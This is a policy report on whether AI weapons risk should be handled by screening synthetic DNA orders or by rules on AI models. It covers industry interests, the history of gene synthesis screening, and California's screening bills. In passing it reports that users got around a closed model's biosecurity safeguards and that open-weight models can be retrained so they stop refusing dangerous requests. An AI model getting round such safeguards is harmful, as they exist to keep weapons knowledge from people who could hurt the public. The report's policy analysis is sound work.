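# Industry interests behind materials-first proposals for AI weapons risk

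## What the materials-first position is and whose interests it touches

In June 2026 the heads of four competing AI developers, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI, signed an open letter asking the United States Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what they sell and to whom. Executives of several DNA companies also signed the letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories gave the rapid progress of AI as their reason for urgency, but the letter contains no request about AI models.

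Making a weapon takes knowledge, which an AI model might supply, and physical materials and equipment, which it cannot. The materials-first position is that governments should prevent weapons misuse mainly by controlling purchases of those materials and equipment, and should place few or no restrictions on AI models. Some AI companies, investors and advocates of freely downloadable models have argued for this. They may be right that the purchase is the best place for a safeguard. They also have a financial interest in keeping models unregulated, so their support for controls on DNA orders may reflect a considered view of biosecurity or a wish to see somebody else regulated.

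### Orders, checks and models

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, which biologists write as a string of letters. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, describes how researchers design such a string on a computer and order the molecule from a manufacturer, as they would any other laboratory supply. Laboratories use these molecules to develop medicines and improve crops. Some instead buy a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on the premises.

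Nucleic acid synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or its chemical relative RNA before shipping. One of its two parts is sequence screening, in which the provider's software compares the order with databases of genetic material from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The length of the stretch examined matters a good deal. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the federal framework of 2024 had providers check each 200-nucleotide window of an order, while the federal policy that replaced it in November 2026 covers orders of 50 nucleotides or more. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays remarks from the journal *Science* in which Kevin Esvelt of MIT says the new policy still leaves a gap, because a buyer could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them.

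A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order a gene from a dangerous virus, so a provider cannot decide whether to ship based on a match alone. Customer screening therefore checks the buyer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the product. The provider then fulfils, delays or rejects the order. *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes this sequence. The signatories of the June letter also wanted providers to keep records, so that investigators could trace a threat to its source even if no single order had looked suspicious.

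AI companies, by contrast, might face model rules, which are legal duties on developers concerning the model itself, such as duties to test it, build in safeguards, report incidents, accept liability or limit its release. How burdensome such a rule is depends on how the developer distributes the model. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer sets in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send requests, so it can refuse some of them, monitor accounts and shut them down. These controls are imperfect. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed that users had got round its biosecurity safeguards, though Anthropic could see them doing it. The users were working scientists,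 and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and modify it. The developer cannot monitor how people use it or recall the copies, and a user with some skill can retrain the model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

### Three claims that people run together

The broadest claim, the regulate-use argument, is that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone. American law already punishes the relevant use. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 made it a crime to develop or possess biological agents as weapons, with a penalty of up to life in prison, and the PATRIOT Act later made it easier to prosecute possession without explicit proof of intent (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). Someone can hold the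 regulate-use argument and want no new controls on materials. The argument's weakness is that prosecution mostly comes after an attack, and an attacker who expects to die in the attack has little reason to fear it.

A narrower claim, the materials-first position, is that governments should control materials instead of models. It starts from the observation, which few people dispute, that a pathogen designed with AI still has to be physically made. ChinaTalk calls DNA providers one of the few chokepoints in that process. This implies that screening is useful, but using it instead of model rules requires a further premise, either that screening would stop so much that model rules could add little, or that model rules would do more harm than they prevent. People who defend this premise often appeal to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools such as search engines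 already allow.

Another position is to control both materials and models, on the ground that each safeguard will sometimes fail. A policy proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026 comes close to this. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, it would require frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general models) to test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. A second set of measures would prepare society for biological and cyber threats. It is unclear from the summary whether those measures include DNA screening, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the June letter.

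Some of the strongest supporters of screening doubt that it is enough in its present form. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new techniques for assembling genomes from short fragments have made gene-length screening insufficient as a standalone safeguard. They write for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit whose co-founders signed the letter. They propose better screening and more checkpoints in the physical supply chain, and they take no position there on model rules. Their evidence counts against relying on today's screening alone, but it does not by itself show that the missing safeguard has to be a duty on AI developers.

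The June letter is consistent with both claims about materials. Its signatories described themselves as people with "a wide range of views on how to approach AI policy". A signature is evidence of support for compulsory screening, but not of any particular view on model rules. It also doesn't commit the signatory's employer, whose lobbyists may be pushing for something else.

### How binding the screening is

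Almost everyone in this debate speaks well of screening, but far fewer have asked for a law requiring every provider to do it.

At the weakest level, screening is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which DNA companies founded in 2009, check sequences and customers under a common protocol. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises US health department guidance that recommends checks by providers and by makers of benchtop machines. A company that ignores the guidance breaks no law. Some legislators prefer to keep screening voluntary. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents a bill on voluntary standards as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". A politician or company that backs this bill supports screening, but not necessarily a legal duty to screen.

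The government can also make screening a condition of its research funding, as it did in April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that recipients of federal life-sciences funding could buy only from providers that followed the framework's rules. An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the White House issued a stronger replacement on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, who must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Breaches can bring immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy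 still reaches suppliers only through customers who take federal money.

A screening mandate would bind every provider, whoever the customer is. The main Senate proposal, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would cover anyone selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, and companies that break the rules would face damages of up to $750,000. In mid-November 2026, its supporters hoped the next Congress would enact a mandate.

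Suppose a privately funded start-up orders from a supplier with no federally funded customers. The supplier may skip the checks under both voluntary guidance and the November policy, and only a mandate would require them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that such suppliers have little reason to bear the cost voluntarily.

### Four positions

Two questions therefore sort the actors: whether they want a mandate on every DNA provider, and whether they accept binding rules on AI models.

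| | For binding model rules | Against binding model rules |
|---|---|---|
| **For a screening mandate** | Layered control | Materials-first |
| **Against a screening mandate** | Models-only | Hands-off |

A company that believes in layered control would support both a screening bill and a rule on AI models that raises its own costs. It might still object to details, such as a clause on liability, but opposing every bill on AI models that comes close to passing would be hard to reconcile with that belief.

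A materials-first company opposes rules on AI models and works to get screening rules passed instead. It names the screening bill it wants, sends people to testify for it and spends part of its lobbying budget on it. A sentence praising screening in a submission against a model bill is much weaker evidence that a company holds this position, because it takes little effort to write.

A models-only actor would want AI developers regulated and DNA sellers left alone. The position would suit a DNA company that does not screen and wants the AI industry held responsible for the problem, or a scientist who fears research delays more than limits on chatbots.

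Hands-off actors oppose both kinds of duty and rely on criminal law and voluntary standards. They can be hard to tell apart from materials-first actors in a debate about AI, since both will argue that a bill regulating AI models has the wrong target. Their positions visibly differ only when a screening mandate is proposed. Even then, many companies publish no position, which doesn't mean they oppose the mandate. An actor that has fought model rules and made no statement on a mandate belongs in the right-hand column, with its row unknown.

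### Who gains and who pays

A screening mandate costs developers of closed models almost nothing because, as ChinaTalk notes, the burden falls primarily on synthesis providers. If screening stops an attack, it also protects the AI company whose product the attacker consulted. Model rules bring testing, disclosure and possible liability, which gives these developers a reason to prefer the materials-first position. But they may also benefit from model rules that force competitors to spend more on safeguards, since they already pay for their own (OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to people who can break ChatGPT's biosafety protections). A closed developer can therefore support layered control without acting against its own business.

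Open-weight developers have more to lose. A duty to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would require control that they give up on release, and liability for what strangers do with modified copies could make release too risky. The websites that host models for download might have to vet or remove them. Screening DNA orders works the same way whichever model the buyer used, and it doesn't restrict open release. If interest alone determined opinion, open-weight developers would be the firmest supporters of the materials-first position. People from such organizations did sign the June letter as individuals, including Aviya Skowron, head of policy at EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, and Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta.

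Investors in AI hold stakes in many young companies. Legal costs that a large developer can absorb may be serious for a start-up, and start-ups that build on other people's open-weight models would suffer if developers stopped releasing them. A screening mandate costs these investors little unless they also own part of a DNA company.

DNA providers would have to obey the mandate, but it would also give the leading firms a partly commercial reason to support it. Franz argues that companies with robust screening bear costs that less conscientious competitors avoid, and that a universal rule would remove this disadvantage and hold foreign sellers to the same standard in the American market. She also thinks providers want to prevent an incident that could bring harsher regulation. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks all endorsed the Senate bill, according to the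 Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). Providers that now undercut them by skipping the checks would lose out. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the policy's risks.

Companies that sell screening software have the simplest interest, because a mandate would require more people to buy their products. One of them, Aclid, endorsed the Senate bill, and its chief executive signed the letter. How much these companies would earn depends on how the mandate is drafted. Under the 2024 framework, providers could use commercial, open-source or in-house tools, and a free tool that passes NIST's tests would limit what anyone could charge. Laboratories would also bear some of the burden, and Esvelt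 expects the November policy to give institutional biosafety officers a great deal of extra work.

An actor's interest in a policy does not make its argument wrong. A DNA company that would profit from a screening mandate can still be right that a competitor that doesn't screen orders is dangerous, and an open-weight developer that stands to lose heavily from a rule on models can be right that the rule would do little for safety. Biosecurity researchers with no AI product to protect signed the same letter as the AI executives. Knowing an actor's interest helps readers decide how far to trust a claim it makes without evidence, and which of its other actions to check the claim against.

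### Why the argument is mostly about DNA

The materials-first position could apply to any weapon, but its proponents talk mostly about DNA because laws already controlled the main materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. The United States has for decades required a federal licence for private possession of plutonium or enriched uranium, and international inspectors account for such material in most other countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its member states to control or declare the toxic chemicals and precursors on its lists. Many ordinary industrial chemicals are not on those lists, but the principle of controlling weapons materials is well established.

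Biology has no equivalent of comparable reach. The Congressional Research Service finds no overarching federal biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. Synthetic DNA fits poorly into a system built around listed organisms, because a buyer may be able to order parts of a pathogen without acquiring the pathogen itself. Other biological materials matter too. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 also quotes, points out that scientists can alter existing DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. Work on the other routes is much less advanced. Sentinel Bio announced a programme on contract laboratories, plasmids (small rings of DNA) and live pathogens only in November 2026.

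## Calls for DNA screening before the AI debate, 2002–2022

In July 2002 Eckard Wimmer and colleagues at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had built a live poliovirus, using its published genetic sequence and short pieces of synthetic DNA ordered by mail. It was the first virus made this way, and much of the alarm concerned the decision to publish. A congressman introduced a resolution criticising the journal *Science* for printing the paper, and early in 2003 a group of journal editors announced that they would sometimes change or reject papers on security grounds. But the poliovirus sequence had been public since 1981, so suppressing the paper would not have made it secret. Wimmer's team had also needed to buy DNA, and within two years a prominent geneticist proposed controlling its sale.

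### From licences to voluntary guidance, 2004–2010

Researchers held the first international conference on synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological parts and organisms, at MIT in June 2004. That October, Nature's *Starting from scratch* (2004) reported that a special session at the conference had discussed the risks but was not meant to produce policy recommendations. Most people in the field agreed that they urgently needed to talk more about safety, but they had not yet formally called for another Asilomar, the 1975 meeting at which geneticists agreed on limits to their own experiments.

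The same year, George Church of Harvard Medical School published a "non-proliferation" proposal that treated DNA synthesis somewhat like a controlled substance. Suppliers would check orders for similarity to dangerous pathogens, and only licensed users could buy synthesis machines and the chemicals they run on. The law would have imposed these duties on sellers and laboratories. Church had a stake in the industry he wanted to regulate, since he co-founded a gene synthesis company, Codon Devices, in 2004. He was not hostile to biotechnology. In *Safeguarding Biology*, he argued that "first, do no harm" should not shrink to "first, do nothing", while conceding that many technologies, including irrigation and insect control, had done serious unintended damage.

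The federal government took up the question through the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. On October 25, 2006, the board unanimously supported a report on the synthesis of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that federal law restricts (NSABB, 2006). The report asked federal agencies to work with industry and scientists to determine which sequences providers should look for and how they should interpret a match. Providers would apply these standards once they existed. Because the board was only advisory, its vote did not change any company's legal obligations.

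A year later the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, led an options study with MIT and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for it. The study described 17 possible measures aimed at companies that sell DNA, owners of synthesis machines, and scientists who use the products. For example, the government could require companies to screen orders, or make machine owners register or obtain a licence. Milder options relied on education and on the committees that already review laboratory safety. The study compared the measures on effectiveness and cost without recommending any. Several would have been binding if Congress or an agency had adopted them.

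In October 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance asking companies that sold double-stranded DNA to check both the sequence and the customer, keep records, and contact the authorities about orders that worried them. The guidance set no penalty for companies that declined. By then, the largest providers had formed the IGSC. *Next steps for access to safe, secure DNA synthesis* explains that the IGSC's protocol added practical detail to the guidance. Under the protocol, members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to bona fide institutions such as government laboratories and universities.

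In six years, proposals had gone from requiring licences to asking companies to screen orders voluntarily. There was a case for caution, because The New Atlantis put synthetic biology at roughly the stage that molecular genetics had reached in the mid- to late 1970s, and strict licensing might have driven researchers out of such a new field. But a malicious buyer would look for the companies least likely to screen voluntarily.

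### The institutes and their funders

The subject drew attention again in 2018, when researchers in Canada published a paper describing how they had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Critics objected that the publication might help non-state groups make weapons. The same year, a National Academies committee reported to the Department of Defense on the risks of synthetic biology. Gronvall (2021), a member of that committee, recalled in *Testimony of Gigi Gronvall on AB70 “Gene Synthesis Providers”* that she had helped write its conclusion that the synthesis of known pathogens, particularly small viruses, was among the most pressing biodefense risks.

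Two institutes did most to turn that concern into policy proposals. A January 2020 report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the World Economic Forum called for a common screening mechanism for providers anywhere in the world. The mechanism would lower the cost of screening for small companies, but companies could still refuse to use it. Gronvall, a senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, asked legislators to make screening mandatory. She told California senators that voluntary participation was "no longer sufficient" and that companies that screened were at a commercial disadvantage to those that didn't.

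Both institutes received substantial biosecurity funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants included $16 million for the Johns Hopkins center in 2017. Open Philanthropy also funded the Center for AI Safety, a research charity whose sister organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, California's 2024 bill to impose safety duties on frontier developers. Critics who say the same money funds biosecurity work and advocacy for AI model rules are therefore right that the funding overlaps, but the link is looser than they sometimes imply, because a grant to a research charity is not a payment for its sister organisation's lobbying.

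The early calls for screening fit poorly with some critics' further suggestion that funders stoked fear of bioweapons to get AI regulated. Church's proposal, the advisory board's report and the 2010 guidance all came before Open Philanthropy was making grants of this kind, and the Sloan Foundation, which paid for the 2007 study, was not part of Open Philanthropy's network. The criticism is stronger for the later period. Since about 2017, the best-known institutes in favour of screening have shared a funder with parts of the AI safety movement, so their endorsements are not wholly independent of that movement.

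The shared funding is also evidence against the opposite suspicion, that screening was always meant to spare AI developers from regulation. A funder with that aim would be unlikely to support organisations that wanted developers regulated. Moskovitz had a commercial interest in AI, as he invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, but his philanthropy supported work on both kinds of safeguard, which is closer to layered control than to the materials-first position.

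### California's attempt at a mandate

Rudy Salas, a Democratic assemblymember from Bakersfield, California, made the first serious attempt to require screening in the United States when he introduced AB 1966 in January 2020. The bill would have had the state's public health department certify gene synthesis providers, but it died in committee. BillTrack50 (2020) lists a postponed committee hearing that March as its last action.

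Salas tried again in December with AB 70. The bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *CA AB70*, kept the earlier design of state-written guidelines and compulsory certification from 2024. By June 2021 the bill had switched to the industry's own standard, and Valley Voice's *Salas’ AB70 tackles bioengineering virus threats* (2021) describes a version that would have required companies operating in California to join the IGSC. The final text, the California Legislature's *Gene synthesis providers* (2021), restored a public alternative to membership. From January 1, 2025, providers and makers of synthesis machines would have had to either join the IGSC or have the department verify that their screening was at least as strong as the consortium's protocol.

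A company that did neither would have faced a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. The bill would also have required anyone receiving state money, facilities or labour to buy only from an approved supplier, inside or outside California. Buyers who broke this rule could have lost all state resources until they complied. The bill exempted scientists who made DNA for themselves or for other researchers.

The bill would have mandated screening, and relying on the IGSC would have let the state use a working standard without having to write one. That reliance was also a weakness, since a company could have met its legal duty by belonging to a body that its own industry ran. Five years later, the California Assembly Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) noted, based on information from a later bill's author and sponsors, that nobody independently verified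 compliance with the consortium's protocol.

Salas argued that criminals could use mail-order DNA to assemble deadly diseases, and that nothing required companies to check what they sold. Gronvall supported him in testimony and in the press. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, also supported him in an op-ed, *California biosecurity bill safeguards bioeconomy and public health* (2021), published while the bill awaited the governor's decision. The bill passed the Assembly 72 to 2 and the Senate 35 to 0, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 67 to 0, according to the vote history in Plural Policy's *Gene synthesis providers*.

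Governor Gavin Newsom (2021) vetoed the bill on October 5. He objected mainly to its funding structure, which would have let the department start charging companies in January 2022, three years before they had to comply and before any programme existed. He called this structure "not implementable". He added that legislators should consider a new regulatory programme in the annual budget. He also questioned whether "a patchwork of state and federal regulations" was the best way to handle an international problem.

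The funding objection was specific, and a redrafted bill could have met it. The patchwork objection was weaker in 2021, because the federal government had issued only voluntary guidance, so a state law had no federal mandate to conflict with. Newsom did not dispute that screening worked or that the risk was real. The bill had passed both houses with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the Assembly dropped the matter in February 2022, as California legislatures almost always do after a veto.

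It is unclear whether any AI company or technology investor took a position on AB 70. Neither Newsom's message nor Gronvall's testimony mentions one, and Valley Voice's account of the bill does not mention AI. Silence would not have been surprising, because few AI companies had reason to think of DNA orders as their concern at the time. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, more than a year after the veto. Moskovitz's philanthropy was supporting the center where Gronvall worked, but that is not a position on the bill. It is also unclear which companies or trade groups opposed the bill, if any did.

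### A narrower duty for state universities

A week after the Assembly let the veto stand, Salas introduced AB 1963, which applied only to public universities. CalMatters' *AB 1963* (2022) shows how amendments weakened the mandate. The bill first required every California State University and University of California campus to buy from IGSC members or risk losing state resources. An amendment in March made this optional. Later that month, the drafters restored the requirement for California State University but only requested that the University of California comply.

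In June they removed the purchasing rule altogether. The version that Newsom signed on August 26, 2022 requires California State University to develop guidance on buying from providers that prevent misuse, and to "consider" including the consortium's criteria. It requests that the University of California do the same. The only binding duty is therefore California State University's duty to write guidance, and DNA sellers have no obligations under the law. The final Assembly vote was 72 to 0. Gronvall testified for this bill too, in *Hearing to Discuss AB1963 "Gene Synthesis Providers"*.

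Even so, the law had some effect. The University of California answered the request with *Guidance on Purchasing Gene Synthesis Equipment or Products*, addressed to researchers, laboratory managers, students and purchasing offices. The Assembly Committee on Health says universities began asking providers to attest to their biosecurity practices. Even without a penalty in the statute, large customers can change the practices of suppliers that want their business.

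### How AI entered the case

California took up a mandate again in 2026 with AB 1864, and by then AI had become part of the argument. The Assembly Committee on Health wrote that AI adds to the risks of synthetic biology by giving more people access to the knowledge needed to produce pathogens and toxins. The bill's sponsors were two AI policy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which had also co-sponsored California's 2025 law on frontier developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) lists Anthropic among the supporters and records no opposition as of the June hearing.

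The sponsors could have made much of their case in 2021. They cited an illegal laboratory that local authorities had found in Reedley, California, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose attempts to make biological weapons in the 1990s failed partly because the group had to collect samples from nature.

AB 1864 became law on September 30, 2026, with Newsom still in office. Providers and makers of benchtop machines that produce or sell in California must follow the 2024 federal framework and publicly attest that they do. The maximum penalty is $5,000 a day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), up from $1,000 in earlier drafts. The law relies on penalties and public attestations instead of the fee-funded state programme in AB 70, so it avoids the main defect Newsom found in that bill. The worry about a patchwork of rules has more substance now than it did with AB 70, because the White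 House replaced the 2024 framework five weeks after California wrote it into law.

Church and Salas based their case for screening only on the availability of mail-order DNA, so it would hold even if chatbots added nothing to an attacker's abilities. Their proposals also predate the AI debate, which rules out the simplest suspicion about AI companies, that they invented the policy to protect themselves. But neither man proposed screening as a substitute for rules on AI models, which were not under discussion at the time, so their support for screening cannot be counted as support for the materials-first position.

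The early dates of these calls do not explain why AI companies began supporting DNA screening after 2022. In those years, their models were becoming more capable in biology, and legislators were beginning to draft rules for the models. A company would have had reason to start praising screening then whether it was worried about misuse or about regulation.

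## How gene synthesis companies came to ask for a mandate, 2009–2026

Several of the best-known DNA companies have asked Congress for a screening mandate, even though the work would fall on them. If AI companies were pushing an unwelcome burden onto another industry, one would expect that industry to complain. In 2009 the DNA companies meant to regulate themselves rather than seek a law, and they split over how much a company should spend on checking its orders.

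### The quarrel over human review

By the mid-2000s many suppliers screened orders, each in its own way. At Blue Heron Biotechnology in Washington state, software compared orders with the genetic sequences of known pathogens, and an employee investigated any close match. In July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30 percent of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. Blue Heron's staff decided the order was legitimate, presumably for vaccine work, and filled it. According to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology, the experts Blue Heron paid to review orders had by then examined many pathogen sequences without finding a customer who meant harm.

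Five German companies, organised as the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), had been drafting a code of conduct under which an expert would assess every match found when screening orders. In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers of synthetic genes, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed dropping the expert and having software check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, which would be faster and cheaper. Stephen Maurer, a Berkeley lawyer who helped write the IASB code, called the contest "a standards war that is a race to the bottom" in a news story that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. He feared that one company with a lower standard could lead the others to lower theirs.

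Other companies objected that the automated system would catch less than existing methods. By September its two backers had retreated, but they still did not join the IASB. When companies met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that November to finish the code, few outside the association would commit to it, as Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards*. GENEART and Blue Heron later declined to sign because the code left technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer directly to the companies.

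### The IGSC and its protocol

Two weeks after the Cambridge meeting, GENEART, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and its own protocol, which kept the human reviewer. By then the two codes were nearly the same in substance, and the companies disagreed mainly over who should control the rules. Any interested firm could help draft the IASB code, but the five large suppliers wrote theirs in private, and only consortium members could change it. Smaller American and European firms worried that the consortium would ignore their interests.

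The International Gene Synthesis Consortium set out its members' duties in *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Members compare the full sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens and with at least one of the large public sequence databanks. They also check the proteins that the DNA could encode, verify each customer's identity, and keep records for at least eight years. In that announcement, members only reserved the right to refuse an order and notify the authorities. *Issues in Science and Technology* described a firmer rule: members had to reject any order encoding an infectious virus or working toxin from the federal select agent list.

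The IGSC's enforcement was weaker than what the IASB, a German group, had planned. The IASB intended to certify companies every year and was considering sending them fake orders for dangerous sequences. A company joining the IGSC must show that it can screen orders, but the IGSC does not require another test afterwards, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, which follows the protocol, calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

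The consortium's five founders claimed in November 2009 to represent about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. People still cite that figure, but it came from the companies themselves, and RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) calls it unverified. In a later release on SynBioBeta, the consortium said it had "grown to represent" approximately 80 percent, the same share its founders had claimed. RAND cites a market analysis in which five members (GenScript, Thermo Fisher, Twist Bioscience, IDT and Eurofins) take 45 to 50 percent of global revenue. The whole membership must therefore have a larger share, but nobody has shown that it is 80 percent.

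Much less is known about the other companies. RAND also cites a map of about 1,000 DNA synthesis companies in 81 countries, of which 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to. Many of the rest must be small, given the leaders' market share, but an attacker needs only one company willing to sell.

### Why a careful company might want a law

Screening software now costs less than the skilled staff who review matches, and several tools are free, according to *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026). Gammack adds that screening delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away revenue, while a provider that skips screening may win the sale.

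RAND's figures allow a rough estimate of the disadvantage. Compliance staff whom RAND consulted expected companies under a mandate to flag 0.5 to 4 percent of orders, and RAND assumed that checking the customer behind each flagged order would cost €100. For illustration, suppose a company fills 10,000 orders a year at €200 each and makes €20 on each before paying for these checks. It would investigate 50 to 400 orders, at a total cost of €5,000 to €40,000. Spread over all its orders, the checks would take 50 cents to €4 out of the €20 it makes on each.

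At the upper end, the checks take a fifth of the company's profit. A rival that skipped them could charge €196 and make as much per order as the careful company makes at €200. It would also ship flagged orders without delay and could take the few orders that the careful company refused, between 1 and 11 a year on RAND's estimates.

A mandate would remove the rival's advantage, but it could raise the careful company's costs too. RAND expects legal review, monitoring and lost productivity to add between one and three times the direct cost, which would raise it from €4 an order to between €8 and €16. If prices stayed at €200, the careful company would be worse off. It would gain only if it could charge more or win back customers from firms that used to undercut it. It could plausibly charge more, because every competitor would face the same duty and synthetic DNA usually makes up less than 1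 percent of a research budget.

The advantage from cheating may be much smaller than this. Some companies say a customer check costs $20, and at that price the rival would save less than a dollar per order. Franz observes that the American companies that lead on security have the largest market shares, so screening has evidently not driven careful firms out of business. The pressure is probably greatest on cheap bulk orders. It may also grow, since the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* that screening was becoming more expensive relative to other business costs.

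Reputation may matter more to these companies than the cost of screening an order. Gammack argues that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work, and Hovde and colleagues report a fear within the industry that a near miss could do as much damage as an incident. A company cannot protect itself from that damage just by screening its own orders more strictly, so it needs its competitors to screen as well.

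The public has an even larger stake. RAND estimated that a European mandate would avoid about €6 of expected losses for every €1 spent, mostly by making pandemics less likely. That ratio depends heavily on an assumed 1 percent chance in 2027 of a biological event as harmful as COVID-19, and about 7 percent of the model's runs produced a net loss. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, which supports screening, commissioned the study. Even if the true benefit is much smaller, most of it goes to people who never buy DNA, so companies have little commercial reason to count it when deciding how much to spend on screening.

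### From self-regulation to a mandate

None of the executives who spoke for the IGSC in its founding announcement asked for a law. IDT's Damon Terrill encouraged other companies to adopt the protocol and invited any with significant business in gene synthesis to join. Participants at the IASB's meeting had likewise stressed the need for self-regulation, according to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009).

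A federal advisory board recommended in 2006 that providers be required to screen orders, but an interagency group chose voluntary guidance, partly to avoid hampering research and putting American suppliers at a disadvantage to foreign ones. The 2009 draft guidance was weaker in one respect than the companies' existing screening. Under the draft, companies would flag an order only if the sequence was closer to a select agent than to anything else, which would have missed the SARS virus because SARS was not on the select agent list. At a workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that firms favouring cheap methods would adopt the federal standard and that others would follow to stay competitive. A careful company therefore has reason to want a mandate only if the required standard is close to its own.

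By 2026 several providers had moved from promoting a voluntary code to asking for compulsory screening.

| | Position in 2009 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **IGSC** | Voluntary protocol | Board chair signed the June letter; the consortium's own position on the Senate bill is unclear |
| **IDT** | Founding member of the IGSC | Endorsed the Senate bill |
| **GenScript** | Founding member of the IGSC | Unclear |
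| **DNA2.0, now ATUM** | Founding member, after proposing automated screening alone | Chief technology officer signed the June letter |
| **Twist Bioscience** | Not yet founded | Endorsed the Senate bill; four executives signed the June letter |
| **Ansa Biotechnologies** | Not yet founded | Chief executive backed the Senate bill; three executives signed the June letter |

The change at the consortium is hard to date. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*, a briefing from the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the IGSC has "long called for policies" that would put companies on equal terms. But the group supports the bill, and such policies need not include a mandate. The chair of the consortium's board, James Diggans, is also Twist's vice president for policy and biosecurity, so his signature on the letter is better evidence of Twist's view than of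 a common position among members. Nobody from GenScript signed the letter, but that does not mean the company opposes a mandate, since nobody from IDT signed it either and IDT had endorsed the Senate bill.

Gammack has made the fullest public case for a mandate of any provider. Writing after the June letter, he asked for a single federal standard with audits and real consequences, and described regulation without them as "a voluntary guideline wearing a government-issued name tag". He also wants better screening software, because AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the databases. His support for audits counts for more than general praise of screening, because auditors would inspect his company too.

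A mandate would require little new from the companies calling for it. Twist already attests, in *Does Twist meet biosecurity screening requirements for the United States?*, that it meets every requirement of the federal screening framework. For such a company, the main change would be that its competitors would have to do the same.

Twist has been less keen on screening where the cost would be high. Companies hope to store computer files as DNA, and a single batch could contain 60 billion short strands. Diggans (2025), in *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, told a technical audience that screening such a batch would be "far too expensive" compared with its market price. One of the options he set out was an exemption in future legislation for machines that both encode the data and make the DNA. He argued, reasonably, that an outsider would have no opportunity to insert a sequence, so obtaining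 a pathogen this way would be extremely difficult. The exemption would also remove a screening cost from a business that Twist may want to enter.

Public endorsements do not show how hard a company is working for a bill. It is unclear how much any of these providers has spent lobbying for a mandate, or whether any asked for softer terms in comments on federal guidance.

### The objections

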